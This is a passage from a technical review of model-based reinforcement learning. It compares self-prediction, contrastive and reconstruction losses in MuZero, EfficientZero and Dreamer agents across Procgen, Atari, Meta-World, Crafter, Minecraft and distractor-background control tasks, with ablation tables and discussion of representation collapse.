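None of the added losses clearly changed performance on the new tasks. On ML-10, a smaller version with ten training tasks, the contrastive and self-prediction losses hurt performance. After practice, plain MuZero succeeded on 94.1% of attempts, the contrastive agent on 60.0% and the self-prediction agent on 51.3%.

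One reason is that the added losses improve MuZero's prediction of states but don't teach it to predict a reward it has never seen. When the task changes, its search still adds up rewards and values from networks trained on the old tasks, so an agent that could predict the arm's movement perfectly would still steer it towards the wrong result. On a new Procgen level, by contrast, coins are still worth collecting, so better latent states help immediately.

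Anand and colleagues suggest several further causes. The training data mostly covers what the old tasks required, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere. The task losses may make the network over-represent features that matter for those tasks. The agent also has to discover the new reward while seeing only its last 15 frames. The researchers suspect this exploration may be the real bottleneck. Agents trained specifically to adapt quickly to new tasks did better on ML-45, at 33% to 40%, but they had some practice on the test tasks and about eight times as much training.

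The contrastive and self-prediction losses lowered success on the ML-45 training tasks by about 20 percentage points, even though Anand and colleagues gave them a tenth of the weight they had on Procgen. The agents trained with these losses therefore had less skill to transfer, which explains part of their trouble on new tasks.

### Board games

Niu and colleagues found that their consistency loss mattered much more in Pong than in LunarLander. It had no clear benefit in TicTacToe, where the agent sees a board. In all three environments, they tracked the cosine similarity between the predicted latent state and the encoded one.

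| Environment | Start | 400,000 steps | 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.987 |
| LunarLander | 0.913 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| TicTacToe | 0.782 | 0.678 | 0.662 |

The angle between the two states shrank to about 9 degrees in Pong but grew to about 49 degrees in TicTacToe. Successive TicTacToe boards differ in only one square, and Niu and colleagues suspected that the consistency loss could then interfere with the rest of training if the optimisation settings were poor. When they switched from Adam, their usual optimiser, to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the agent with the consistency loss did learn more slowly at first.

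Reconstruction seems to suit board games better. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero for 9 × 9 Go and for Gomoku, and played each agent 200 times against one trained without a decoder. With their opponents' Elo ratings fixed at 1,000, the decoder agents earned 1,089 in Go and 1,049 in Gomoku, equivalent to winning about 62% and 57% of the games. Guei and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind per game, so another training run might have turned out differently, and they don't count the effect as significant. A small gain would make sense, because every stone on a board can matter, so learning to reconstruct them all wastes little of the network's capacity.

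The Atari agents already had a consistency loss, so comparing them with and without the decoder measures what reconstruction adds to self-prediction. The decoder made almost no difference in Pong (19.7 against 20.1) and Breakout (359 against 383), but the agent with the decoder scored higher in Ms. Pacman (4,529 against 3,733).

### Two small control problems

The earliest of these tests appeared in February 2021, nine months before EfficientZero. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) followed MuZero's latent states through an episode. The states the dynamics function predicted occupied a different region of latent space from those the encoder computed for the same moments. They tried two remedies, a decoder and a loss that pulls the predicted state towards the encoded one. They call the second loss contrastive, but it is a self-prediction loss, because it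 uses no unrelated states and blocks the gradient through its target.

De Vries and colleagues trained agents on CartPole and MountainCar, two games in which the agent observes only a few numbers. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright and earns a reward at every step. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and its rewards teach it nothing useful until it reaches the top. Plain MuZero succeeded about 75% of the time in CartPole, and neither loss helped. In MountainCar, both losses sped up learning, self-prediction more than reconstruction, though every agent reached the same final score. De Vries and colleagues suggested that the losses help most when rewards are sparse, because the network otherwise has little to learn from.

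The MountainCar agents were then allowed to see the real state only once every so many steps. All of them coped with gaps of 10 steps. With longer gaps, performance declined for every agent except one, a self-prediction agent with a latent state of only four numbers. It still solved the problem with gaps of 200 steps, the length of a whole episode, which meant it saw the real state only at the start. This is one run of one agent, but it shows that a model trained to predict a few steps ahead can stay accurate for far longer.

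### A student comparison on Atari 100k

Ye and colleagues did not compare self-prediction with reconstruction, but Popovici (2025) did in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*. He added each loss alone to MuZero Reanalyse, with EfficientZero's weight of 2 and no image augmentation, and trained every agent on about two hours of play. The table gives mean scores with 95% confidence intervals, from ten runs in Pong and five in the other games.

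| Game | MuZero | With consistency loss | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 7.4 (2.9–12.1) | 12.1 (6.5–16.8) | 8.4 (3.3–13.3) |
| Breakout | 66 (43–101) | 88 (71–105) | 45 (35–54) |
| Ms. Pacman | 923 (786–1,043) | 649 (547–766) | 644 (549–741) |

The consistency loss probably helped in Pong and Breakout, though its intervals overlap with plain MuZero's. Both losses hurt performance in Ms. Pacman. Reconstruction helped in none of the three games, and in Breakout every run with it scored below every run with the consistency loss.

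Popovici also varied the weight of the losses in Pong. With the consistency loss, the mean was 12.1 at a weight of 2, 3.7 at 4, 11.7 at 8 and 0.2 at 16. He takes this as a sign that the losses need careful tuning for each game. The intervals are wide, though, so some of the variation may be chance.

More worryingly, his plain MuZero averaged 7.4 points in Pong, while Ye and colleagues' averaged −6.7. This 14-point gap must come from chance or from details such as the optimiser and the normalisation, and it is about three times the effect of the consistency loss in his own experiment. The loss may have helped EfficientZero partly by making up for a baseline that was weak for other reasons.

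### Where the added losses help

Niu and colleagues conclude from their comparison of Pong, LunarLander and TicTacToe that the consistency loss is critical only for ordinary images. Their maze result and the MountainCar result both conflict with this. In the maze, the agent also observes a list of numbers, yet only an agent with the loss learned the task. Both tasks have sparse rewards, which fits the hypothesis of de Vries and colleagues.

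Sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation either, since TicTacToe gives only one result per game. But Niu and colleagues point out that every board game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and that result gives information about each earlier position. In a maze, a run that never reaches the goal gives the value network nothing to learn from.

Most of the results fit a broader rule that an added loss helps when the task losses give the network too little guidance, either because it must find a few important objects in an image or because its targets hardly vary. Neither condition holds in CartPole or LunarLander. Ms. Pacman is an exception, because it uses images but the consistency loss did little for it in EfficientZero and LightZero and made results worse in Popovici's thesis. Chaser, a Procgen game in the style of Ms. Pacman, had one of the largest gains. The experiments differ in the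 amount of data, the number of levels and the size of the networks, so they can't show which of these differences matters.

Reconstruction appears to need more data than self-prediction. It did not help after two hours of Atari, but it improved MuZero after 30 million frames of Procgen and did best of all with unlimited levels. A decoder has to learn to draw everything on the screen, which is harder with few screens to learn from.

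## Ablation experiments in DreamerV3: reconstruction as the main signal

Popovici found no benefit from adding reconstruction to MuZero, but the Dreamer agents have always used it. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described a revised version of DreamerV3 and tested how much of its performance depends on reconstruction.

### A latent state with a memory

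Dreamer's latent state has two parts. The recurrent state $h_t$ is a long vector that carries information forward from earlier steps. The other part, $z_t$, is a set of discrete variables that describe the present observation. In the default model, which has 200 million parameters, $h_t$ has 8,192 numbers and each variable in $z_t$ takes one of 64 values. At every step of a stored game, the world model does four things:

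1. The sequence model updates the memory from the previous latent state and action, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$.
2. The dynamics predictor uses the memory alone to give probabilities for the new variables, $p(z_t\mid h_t)$.
3. The encoder gives its own probabilities for the same variables, $q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)$, using both the memory and the real observation $o_t$. The model then draws $z_t$ from these.
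4. Three further networks read $h_t$ and $z_t$ together. The decoder rebuilds the observation, and two smaller heads predict the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$.

The memory lets the latent state include what a single image cannot show, such as the direction of the ball in Pong.

MuZero trains its policy on the results of a tree search, but Dreamer trains an actor and a critic on imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from the latent state of a stored moment, and the actor chooses an action. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor then produce the next latent state, and the two heads predict the reward and whether the episode continues. This repeats for 15 steps without any images. The critic estimates the value of each latent state, including rewards beyond the last step, and the actor becomes more likely to choose actions whose returns exceeded the critic's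 estimate. During play, Dreamer samples its action from the actor without looking ahead.

### The three parts of the loss

The world model minimises a weighted sum over the steps of each stored sequence:

$$L=\sum_{t}\left(L_{\text{pred}}+L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}\right)$$

The prediction loss covers everything that the model reads out of its latent state:

$$L_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

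The first term of DreamerV3's prediction loss is the reconstruction loss. All three terms have a weight of 1, but they do not have equal influence, because an image contains thousands of numbers to reconstruct at every step, while the reward is one number and is often zero.

The other two losses compare the dynamics predictor with the encoder. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\sum q\ln(q/p)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

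$$L_{\text{dyn}}=\max\left(1,\ \text{KL}\big[\text{sg}(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t))\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big]\right)$$

$$L_{\text{rep}}=\max\left(1,\ \text{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\big\|\,\text{sg}(p(z_t\mid h_t))\big]\right)$$

The two losses have the same value and differ only in the position of the stop-gradient, sg. The dynamics loss moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, while the representation loss moves the encoder's output towards the prediction, making the latent state easier to predict. The dynamics loss has a weight of 1 and the representation loss a weight of 0.1, a ratio of ten to one. In the 2023 version, Hafner and colleagues gave the dynamics loss a weight of 0.5, so the ratio was five to one.

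The representation loss lets the model drop details it cannot predict, while reconstruction pushes it to keep them. According to Hafner and colleagues, earlier world models had to balance the two losses differently for each kind of environment. Complex scenes contain much detail that is irrelevant to control and need a strong push towards simple representations, but in games with simple graphics a few pixels may decide the outcome. They report that a small representation loss combined with clipping at 1 works for both.

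### What free bits prevent

The clipping, a technique known as free bits, helps prevent collapse. Without it, the model could minimize both KL losses by making $z_t$ constant. With it, a divergence below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) counts as 1, so simplifying the latent state further doesn't reduce either loss. The two losses then have no gradient, and only the prediction loss trains the model.

Suppose $z_t$ is a single variable for the colour of the light, and the encoder is certain the light is green. If the dynamics predictor gives green a probability of 0.1, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.3 nats, and both losses act. At a probability of 0.5 the divergence is 0.69 nats, which is below the limit of 1 nat, so training on it stops. The predictor could therefore keep giving green a probability of 0.5 even if the light alternates with perfect regularity. This matters less in a full-sized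 model, because the limit applies to all the variables together and a single variable with 64 values can carry up to 4.2 nats.

In Dreamer, reconstruction makes the latent state informative. Free bits remove the encoder's incentive to discard the last nat of information, but they do not force it to record anything.

### The dynamics loss as self-prediction

The dynamics loss trains the model to predict the encoder's output for the actual next observation, with a stop-gradient on that target. It is therefore a self-prediction loss in the same sense as those in SPR and EfficientZero. Its gradients also reach the encoder through the earlier latent state that the prediction starts from.

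Dreamer trains self-prediction one step at a time, and the encoder corrects the latent state with a real observation before each new prediction. EfficientZero instead unrolls its model for five steps without correction. Dreamer's representation loss also sends a weak gradient through the target, a gradient that SPR and EfficientZero block completely.

Dreamer also compares probabilities rather than vectors. When a coin toss decides the colour of the light, Dreamer's predictor does best by giving each colour a probability of 0.5, whereas MuZero's deterministic model would predict a blend. Dreamer then samples one colour in each imagined sequence, so the actor can practise responding to each colour separately.

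### Blocking one signal at a time

Hafner and colleagues trained the full agent and two altered versions on 14 tasks. One altered version blocks the gradients of the reward and value predictions before they reach the latent state, and the other does the same to the reconstruction gradients. The affected networks still learn to make predictions from the latent state, but they no longer shape it. All three versions keep the two KL losses.

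| Domain | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Atlantis, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge | Play 2D games from images |
| Crafter | One task | Survive and craft tools in a 2D world |
| DMLab | Goals Small, Nonmatching | Find goals and choose objects in 3D rooms |
| PinPad | Five, Six | Step on pads in the right order |
| ProcGen | Bossfight, Caveflyer | Play 2D games with generated levels |
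| Control from joint readings | Dog Run, Reacher Hard | Move simulated robots |
| Control from images | Acrobot Sparse, Humanoid Run | Move simulated robots |

Averaged over the 14 tasks, blocking the reconstruction gradients lowered performance much more than blocking the reward and value gradients. Hafner and colleagues write that reward and value gradients improve performance further on only some of the tasks. They conclude that Dreamer learns mostly from its world model's unsupervised objective, unlike earlier algorithms such as MuZero, which learn mainly from reward and value. They suggest that future versions could therefore learn from data without rewards before starting on a task. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, reports that their later agent, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds in Minecraft after being trained only on recorded data.

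The ablation results appear as learning curves without a table of final scores, so they support a ranking of the two signals better than they support any exact figure. The Atari runs lasted about 20 million frames, 50 times as many as the Atari 100k benchmark allows, so the advantage of reconstruction does not depend on extreme scarcity of data.

Earlier, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, ran the same two ablations on 55 Atari games and reported the results as counts.

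| Gradient blocked | Better | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 3 | 51 | 1 |
| Reward prediction | 15 | 22 | 18 |

The first row clearly shows that DreamerV2 needed reconstruction. The 22 to 15 split in the second row is close to what chance would give. If the reward gradients made no difference and each of the 37 games without a tie were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would come up about one time in three. The paper suggests that 15 games improved because a representation not tied to the rewards seen so far may generalise better to new situations. That is plausible, but the experiment measured scores only on the training games.

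### Why the rest of the loss was not enough

Dreamer did badly with reconstruction blocked, even though it still trained its latent state on reward, value and a form of self-prediction. These losses are in principle close to EfficientZero's, and by the ordering of Ni and colleagues, a latent state that satisfied them would be sufficient for choosing the best actions.

Part of the reason may be the representation loss, which pushes the encoder towards whatever is easiest to predict. Without reconstruction, only the reward and value signals counteract this, and they do so weakly where rewards are rare. *HarmonyDream*, a paper on balancing the tasks inside a world model, similarly argues that sparse rewards may provide too little signal for a model to learn a good representation from reward alone. Hafner and colleagues did not measure how much information the latent states kept, so partial collapse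 of the representation remains a guess.

The ablated agent also ran with settings chosen for the complete one, as the ablated versions of EfficientZero did. A self-predictive agent designed from scratch would not use one-step predictions and a gradient through the target. The ablation shows that Dreamer's KL losses cannot replace its decoder, but it leaves open whether another self-prediction loss could. Other groups have since reported that their decoder-free variants are competitive, including Hauri and Zenke on Crafter and Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) on simulated robots.

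### Why the result need not hold for MuZero

A poor latent state harms Dreamer in ways that need not hold for MuZero, mainly because Dreamer's actor learns only from imagined sequences. If the latent state in Pong leaves out the ball, the ball is missing from every sequence the actor trains on. The reward predictor can then only estimate how often points are lost on average, so moving the paddle towards the ball brings no higher imagined return than moving it away, and the actor can't learn to do it.

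MuZero's value targets in Atari include ten real rewards, regardless of what its model leaves out. Its policy loss also trains the encoder directly, so if telling two screens apart would help the policy match the search's choice, the encoder can learn to do so. In the 2023 version of Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model, the critic and the actor without sharing gradients, so neither the actor's nor the critic's loss could correct the latent state. The later version's ablation blocks value gradients, which implies that they otherwise reach the latent state in that version. They probably come from an additional critic loss on stored games, which the later version includes with a weight of 0.3. The actor's gradients still don't reach the latent state.

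The size of reconstruction's effect in Dreamer is a poor guide to what it would do for MuZero. When Anand and colleagues added reconstruction to MuZero on Procgen, they found only a modest gain, whereas Dreamer depends heavily on it.

### How rich the model becomes

Dreamer's model retains far more detail than the reward requires. Given five images from an unseen video and the full list of actions, it can predict the next 45 frames of a maze or a walking robot. The reconstruction loss directly trains the model to keep this detail, so the predictions are not evidence that training for task performance produces rich models.

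The version with blocked reward and value gradients is more informative, because its latent state receives no gradient from the task but still supports a policy that plays well. Learning to predict observations was enough to capture what the actor needed. Reward still influenced the model indirectly, since it trained the actor, whose actions determine which observations the model learns from. For example, an agent that never left the first room of a maze would have an accurate model of only that room.

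These 14 tasks also suit reconstruction because the objects that matter, such as a pad, a goal or an enemy, are usually visible, and rebuilding the observation forces the model to represent at least the larger ones. The theory predicts that reconstruction will work less well where the screen is full of regular but irrelevant motion. The two ProcGen games include visual distractions, but two tasks are too few to test that prediction.

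### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a player explores a randomly generated 3D world, collects materials and makes tools. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. An agent must first obtain wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone, iron and an iron pickaxe, among other items. Hafner and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each of 12 such milestones, ending with the diamond, and gave each reward at most once per episode. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, so even an agent that reaches all 12 milestones averages only one of these rewards per 3,000 steps over a full episode. The only other rewards were 0.01 for each heart of health regained and −0.01 for each lost.

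At every step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image in three colours (12,288 numbers) and lists of the items it holds and has held. Dreamer reconstructs its inputs, so these lists probably also taught the model a good deal about the task. Predicting that a block of wood will appear in the inventory is close to predicting the reward for it.

All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play. Hafner and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm that had done so from scratch, without human examples or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. Two simplifications helped the agents, which could craft items with single actions and break blocks within a few steps. Under the normal block-breaking rule, an agent must hold one button for hundreds of steps, and a random policy with 25 actions has about a 1 in $10^{560}$ chance of doing so for 400 steps.

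Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3's agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Their average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the model-free algorithm IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, which are also model-free. Some of these baselines got as far as the iron pickaxe without reconstructing anything, which shows that the milestone rewards themselves guide an agent a long way.

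The diamond result fits the idea that reconstruction helps most when rewards are sparse, but it is weak evidence. The ablation's 14 tasks did not include Minecraft, so these experiments don't show how Dreamer would have done there without its decoder. Dreamer also differs from the three baselines in nearly everything else, including its size and its training on imagined trajectories.

A rich world model does not solve exploration either. On Deep Sea, a small test in which only one long sequence of correct moves leads to the reward, DreamerV3 scored 0.00, while Boot DQN, an algorithm designed to explore, scored 1.00. On Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored 0, DreamerV3 reached 1,852 points after 200 million frames, but PPO reached 2,368 without a world model.

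## Experiments that remove reconstruction or add visual distractions

Hafner and colleagues showed that DreamerV3 learns mostly through its decoder. Their ablation doesn't show whether the agent needs to reconstruct pixels specifically or just needs some target that provides information at every step. Other researchers have tried different targets in Dreamer, and several have added moving backgrounds to the tasks to find out when reconstruction stops helping.

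### How a background can crowd out a ball

A reconstruction loss adds up the error over every pixel, so an object's weight in the loss depends on its area, regardless of its importance. On a greyscale screen of 64 × 64 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a model that leaves out a 4 × 4 ball differing from its surroundings by 0.5 has a squared error of 16 × 0.5², or 4. A model that draws the ball but is off by 0.032 on each of the other 4,080 pixels, a difference too small to notice, has an error of about 4.2. A network without the capacity to do both therefore reduces its loss about as much by correcting the background as by drawing the ball.

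The network soon learns to reconstruct a still background, and the error there falls to almost nothing. A video playing behind the task keeps showing new detail, so its share of the loss stays large. *MuDreamer* calls the resulting failure "object vanishing" and gives the example of Cup Catch, a task in which the agent must swing a tethered ball into a cup.

### Robots in front of traffic

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of tasks in which an agent controls a simulated body, such as a walker or a jointed finger, and can do so from camera images. Each task is worth up to 1,000 points. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) replaced the plain background of six tasks with clips of people driving cars, taken from a public video collection.

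Their simple agent added two losses to a model-free algorithm, one for predicting the next latent state and one for predicting the reward from that predicted state. Putting video behind the robot changed the agent's scores only slightly. The first version of Dreamer failed on some tasks and did worse than the simple agent on most. Adding full reconstruction to the simple agent also lowered its scores, so Dreamer's other parts can't fully explain its worse results.

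The simple agent depended mainly on its reward loss. Without it, the agent's latent states collapsed, even though the critic was still learning from rewards. Tomar and colleagues suggest that the critic's estimates are too noisy early in training to guide the encoder when distractions are present. Removing the latent prediction hurt performance much less than removing the reward loss.

All six tasks give dense rewards, so predicting the reward was informative at nearly every step. Tomar and colleagues also tested Cup Catch, where rewards are sparse, using a decoder that had to reconstruct only the relevant objects on a black background. This was enough for robust performance, and they argue that reconstructing the whole screen can be harmful when it contains distractions. The result comes from one task, and the researchers had to specify which pixels mattered. They acknowledge that how an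 agent could identify those pixels itself remains an open question.

*MuDreamer* reports scores for the same kind of background on 20 tasks. Its version of DreamerV3 averaged 84 points with traffic behind the robot, where random actions earn 48. The published average for DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds is 740. Some of that drop could come from the re-implementation, but it is so large that the background is almost certainly the main cause. In Cup Catch the agent earned 28 points, slightly fewer than random play, and its decoder reconstructed the background but not the robot's body.

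Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, compared three training signals inside the first version of Dreamer:

- *Reconstruction.* The agent keeps its usual decoder.
- *Self-prediction.* The latent state must predict the embedding that a slow-moving encoder computes from a later image.
- *Contrastive.* Given a latent state and the actions that follow it, the model must recognise patches of the image that really came later among patches from other sequences.

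On plain backgrounds, Dreamer, the contrastive agent and the self-predictive agent all ended at about the same level. With coloured balls bouncing behind the robot, the self-predictive agent stayed near its starting score on all three tasks, while the contrastive agent matched or beat Dreamer on two of them. With film in the background, only the contrastive agent made much progress. The results are learning curves from three tasks with three runs each, without a table of scores, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the agents than for the size of the differences between them.

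It isn't clear why the contrastive agent ignored the film. The film identifies the right later image at least as well as the robot's posture does, so a network could satisfy the loss by encoding the film. Li suggests that matching many small patches favours information that distractions don't consistently provide, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

The failure of self-prediction fits the MinAtar results of Voelcker and colleagues, in which moving distractions sometimes stopped learning altogether. It is harder to reconcile with the results of the simple agent, which also predicted its own latent states but coped with distractions. One difference is that the simple agent's critic trained the encoder directly on real rewards, whereas Dreamer's first version trained its latent state only with the world model's losses.

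### A disagreement about SPR

A 2021 result contradicts an earlier ablation by Schwarzer and colleagues, who found that self-prediction nearly doubled the mean score without image augmentation. Tomar and colleagues retrained SPR without augmentation on 25 Atari 100k games, and it did no better than DER, the tuned Rainbow agent that has no self-prediction loss. They consider the earlier comparison unfair because Schwarzer and colleagues' version without augmentation also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

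Some of the gain that Schwarzer and colleagues measured may therefore come from dropout. EfficientZero's self-prediction loss also helped without augmentation, so this doubt doesn't apply to it.

### What can take the decoder's place

Four groups have replaced reconstruction with a different target in later versions of Dreamer. The earliest of the four resulting agents, DreamingV2 (2022), uses a contrastive loss, according to Hauri and Zenke.

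MuDreamer (2024) has two new heads. One is trained to predict the value of the latent state, using the rewards that followed in stored games. The other predicts the action taken between the previous latent state and the new image, given that state and the image's features. In the light world, a network can predict the action from position alone, so this loss does not train it to represent scenery that changes by itself or an approaching enemy. Only the reward and value losses can make the network represent the enemy.

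MuDreamer's value and action heads contribute about equally. On the 20 control tasks with plain backgrounds, the full model averaged 785 points, compared with 629 without the value head, 648 without the action head and 505 without either. *MuDreamer* reports that predicting actions helped most where rewards were sparse.

The researchers also trained a separate decoder that did not influence the agent. On plain backgrounds it could easily reconstruct the scene, although no loss had trained the latent states to store an image. With traffic in the background, it reconstructed the robot's body against a blurred or single-coloured backdrop.

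Dreamer-CDP (2026) predicts features of the next image. Its encoder computes an embedding and then the discrete variables of the latent state. A new predictor uses the model's memory to predict the next embedding, and it trains on the same kind of cosine loss as EfficientZero, with a stop-gradient on the target. DreamerV3's latent prediction has discrete targets and free bits, whereas the new loss compares 4,096 continuous numbers and always stays active. Hauri and Zenke suspect that discrete targets held back earlier agents without decoders, though they didn't test the effect of free bits. The agent needed both kinds of prediction, and its score on Crafter fell from 16.2% to 6.3% without DreamerV3's latent prediction losses.

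Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, train the latent state to match the embedding of the current image. A linear layer maps the latent state to a vector of the same size as the embedding. The loss then uses the correlation $C_{ij}$, over a batch of 1,024 moments, between feature $i$ of that vector and feature $j$ of the embedding:

$$L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i\left(1-C_{ii}\right)^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

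The first sum is lowest when each feature agrees with its counterpart. A constant feature has no correlation with anything and adds 1 to the loss, which discourages collapse. The second sum, with a small weight of $\alpha=0.0005$, discourages features from duplicating one another. This loss doesn't involve predicting future time steps, so the model still has to learn prediction from Dreamer's own losses.

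Morihira and colleagues report R2-Dreamer's scores only as curves, which show it competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks. It did substantially better than DreamerV3 on five control tasks with the important objects shrunk, such as Cup Catch with the ball at a twelfth of its size. This is as expected, because a small ball contributes little to the reconstruction loss compared with the background, even when the background stands still. They didn't test moving backgrounds. R2-Dreamer trained in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for their own version of DreamerV3 with its decoder.

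The table gives the results for which there are numbers. The fourth column shows the same agent with nothing in the decoder's place.

| Benchmark | Agent | Score | Nothing in the decoder's place | DreamerV3 in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 control tasks, mean | MuDreamer | 785 | 505 | 740 |
| The same tasks in front of traffic | MuDreamer | 517 | – | 84 |
| Atari 100k, mean | MuDreamer | 126% | – | 112% |
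| Atari 100k, median | MuDreamer | 43% | – | 49% |
| Crafter score | Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| Crafter score | MuDreamer, run by Hauri and Zenke | 7.3% | – | 14.5% |
| Crafter total reward | Dreamer-CDP | 9.8 | – | 11.7 |

DreamerV3's two Crafter results and its 740 on the control tasks come from earlier publications, so the agents in those rows did not share code or settings. Dreamer-CDP's lead in Crafter score could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The Crafter score puts the most weight on achievements that the agent rarely reaches, so an agent can score higher and still collect less reward.

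### Taking out the decoder and adding nothing

The variants in the fourth column come closest to the ablation by Hafner and colleagues. They keep the reward loss and Dreamer's latent prediction, and their results confirm that these are not enough. Morihira and colleagues ran a third such variant, which also did badly. When Morihira's team removed image augmentation from DreamerPro, an earlier agent without a decoder, its performance fell to nearly the same level.

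The agent without a decoder kept about 68% of DreamerV3's score on the control tasks, where most rewards are dense, but 22% on Crafter, where rewards are sparse. A reward at every step can apparently replace some of the training signal from the decoder.

The experiments also suggest that collapse is part of the cause. *MuDreamer* tracked the encoder's features in an agent without a decoder. The agent guards against collapse with batch normalisation, a layer that keeps each feature varying across a batch of images. Without that layer, the features became constant in some tasks, and the average score over 20 tasks fell from 785 to 690.

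The weights of the KL losses mattered even more. MuDreamer averaged 601 with the weights from the 2023 DreamerV3, which make the representation loss twice as strong, and floors became plain surfaces in the reconstructed scenes. The ablation by Hafner and colleagues used an equally strong representation loss, which probably caused part of the damage there.

### Value prediction without latent prediction

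*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) uses neither reconstruction nor latent prediction. Its agent learns only from recorded data and must then reach goals given as target observations. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, so the return from any recorded state to a later one on the same path can be calculated from the number of steps between them. With a discount of 0.9, a state three steps before the goal has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The model unrolls up to 16 steps, and each predicted latent state only has to give the right value.

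They compared this with a version that learned to predict the next latent state. Latent prediction cut the error in predicted states by one to eight orders of magnitude, but the success rate did not improve on any of the four datasets they tracked. The success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one robot-arm dataset and from 79.2% to 0% on another.

The latent-prediction version dropped to zero on an image dataset, which Hu and Xu attribute to collapse. Unlike SPR and EfficientZero, it had no stop-gradient or other safeguard against collapse, so the result doesn't contradict the ablations of those methods.

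Collapse can't explain the other drop, because on that dataset the encoder receives the state of the arm as a list of numbers and passes it on unchanged. A more likely cause is that the latent-prediction version trains its value network only on encoded states but uses it to evaluate predicted states during planning. VPFlow trains its value network on the predicted states it evaluates during planning.

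The paper also compares VPFlow with three planners that predict latent states and do have safeguards. All three scored zero on 12 of 13 image datasets. But they search over raw actions, and when Hu and Xu made VPFlow do the same, its success rate over 30 datasets fell from 52.1% to 10.0%. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the training loss.

In 2021, Tomar and colleagues tried something similar, training their transition model to match the critic's values, and got worse results than with latent prediction. Their targets came from a critic that was still learning while distracting video played in the background. VPFlow's targets are exact and cover many goals, which requires more of a model than MuZero's single reward does. So VPFlow is better evidence for training on many accurate values than for MuZero's original loss.

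### How much of the benefit belongs to pixels

On plain backgrounds, reconstruction seems to help Dreamer mostly by providing an informative target at every step, and that target need not be pixels. Removing the decoder without replacing it lowered scores on the control tasks by about 235 points, and adding value and action prediction then raised them by about 280. On Crafter, removing the decoder lowered the score by 11 percentage points, and Dreamer-CDP raised it by 13. Differences between implementations could shift these numbers but are unlikely to reverse them.

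Pixel reconstruction is easier to get right because it needs no safeguard against collapse, whereas each replacement came with one. MuDreamer needed batch normalisation and new loss weights, and Hauri and Zenke trained their predictor at about 67 times the encoder's learning rate.

Reconstruction may also retain an advantage where rewards are sparse. On the version of Cartpole Swingup that rewards only success, DreamerV3 scored 793 and MuDreamer 582. MuDreamer also scored only half as much as DreamerV3 on Crafter, which Hauri and Zenke attribute to the weak signal that actions provide there. Dreamer-CDP closed that gap without reconstructing pixels, at least on the Crafter score, so MuDreamer's weakness may come from its particular prediction target.

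Reconstruction hurts performance when video plays behind the task, but an informative target at every step isn't enough for an agent to do well. Li's self-predictive agent had such a target and learned almost nothing. With traffic video in the background, even MuDreamer scored 0 on the sparse Cartpole task and 14 on Reacher Hard. The targets that worked with background video were mostly tied to the reward or to something the agent controls, such as its own actions or the pixels of the robot.

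All of this evidence on replacing the decoder comes from Dreamer. MuZero should depend less on any added target because its value and policy losses also train the encoder, but none of these experiments tested this by running MuZero or EfficientZero with video backgrounds.

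## Tests of trained models: judging other policies and serving other rewards

Ablations compare scores only on the task an agent trained for, so researchers have to test the trained model directly to learn whether it would also give the right values for a policy the agent has never followed, or support good play after the reward changes.

The answer matters for how far an agent's abilities depend on its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not whether a particular agent would keep its abilities if its goal changed. An agent whose model holds only what one reward required would have to relearn much of its world to pursue another goal, while an agent with a richer model could reuse its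 knowledge for goals it wasn't trained to pursue.

### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

He et al. trained MuZero on three deterministic environments where the agent sees everything it needs. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For Breakout, they ran EfficientZero's code without its improvements and trained for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000. None of the agents had a self-prediction or reconstruction loss.

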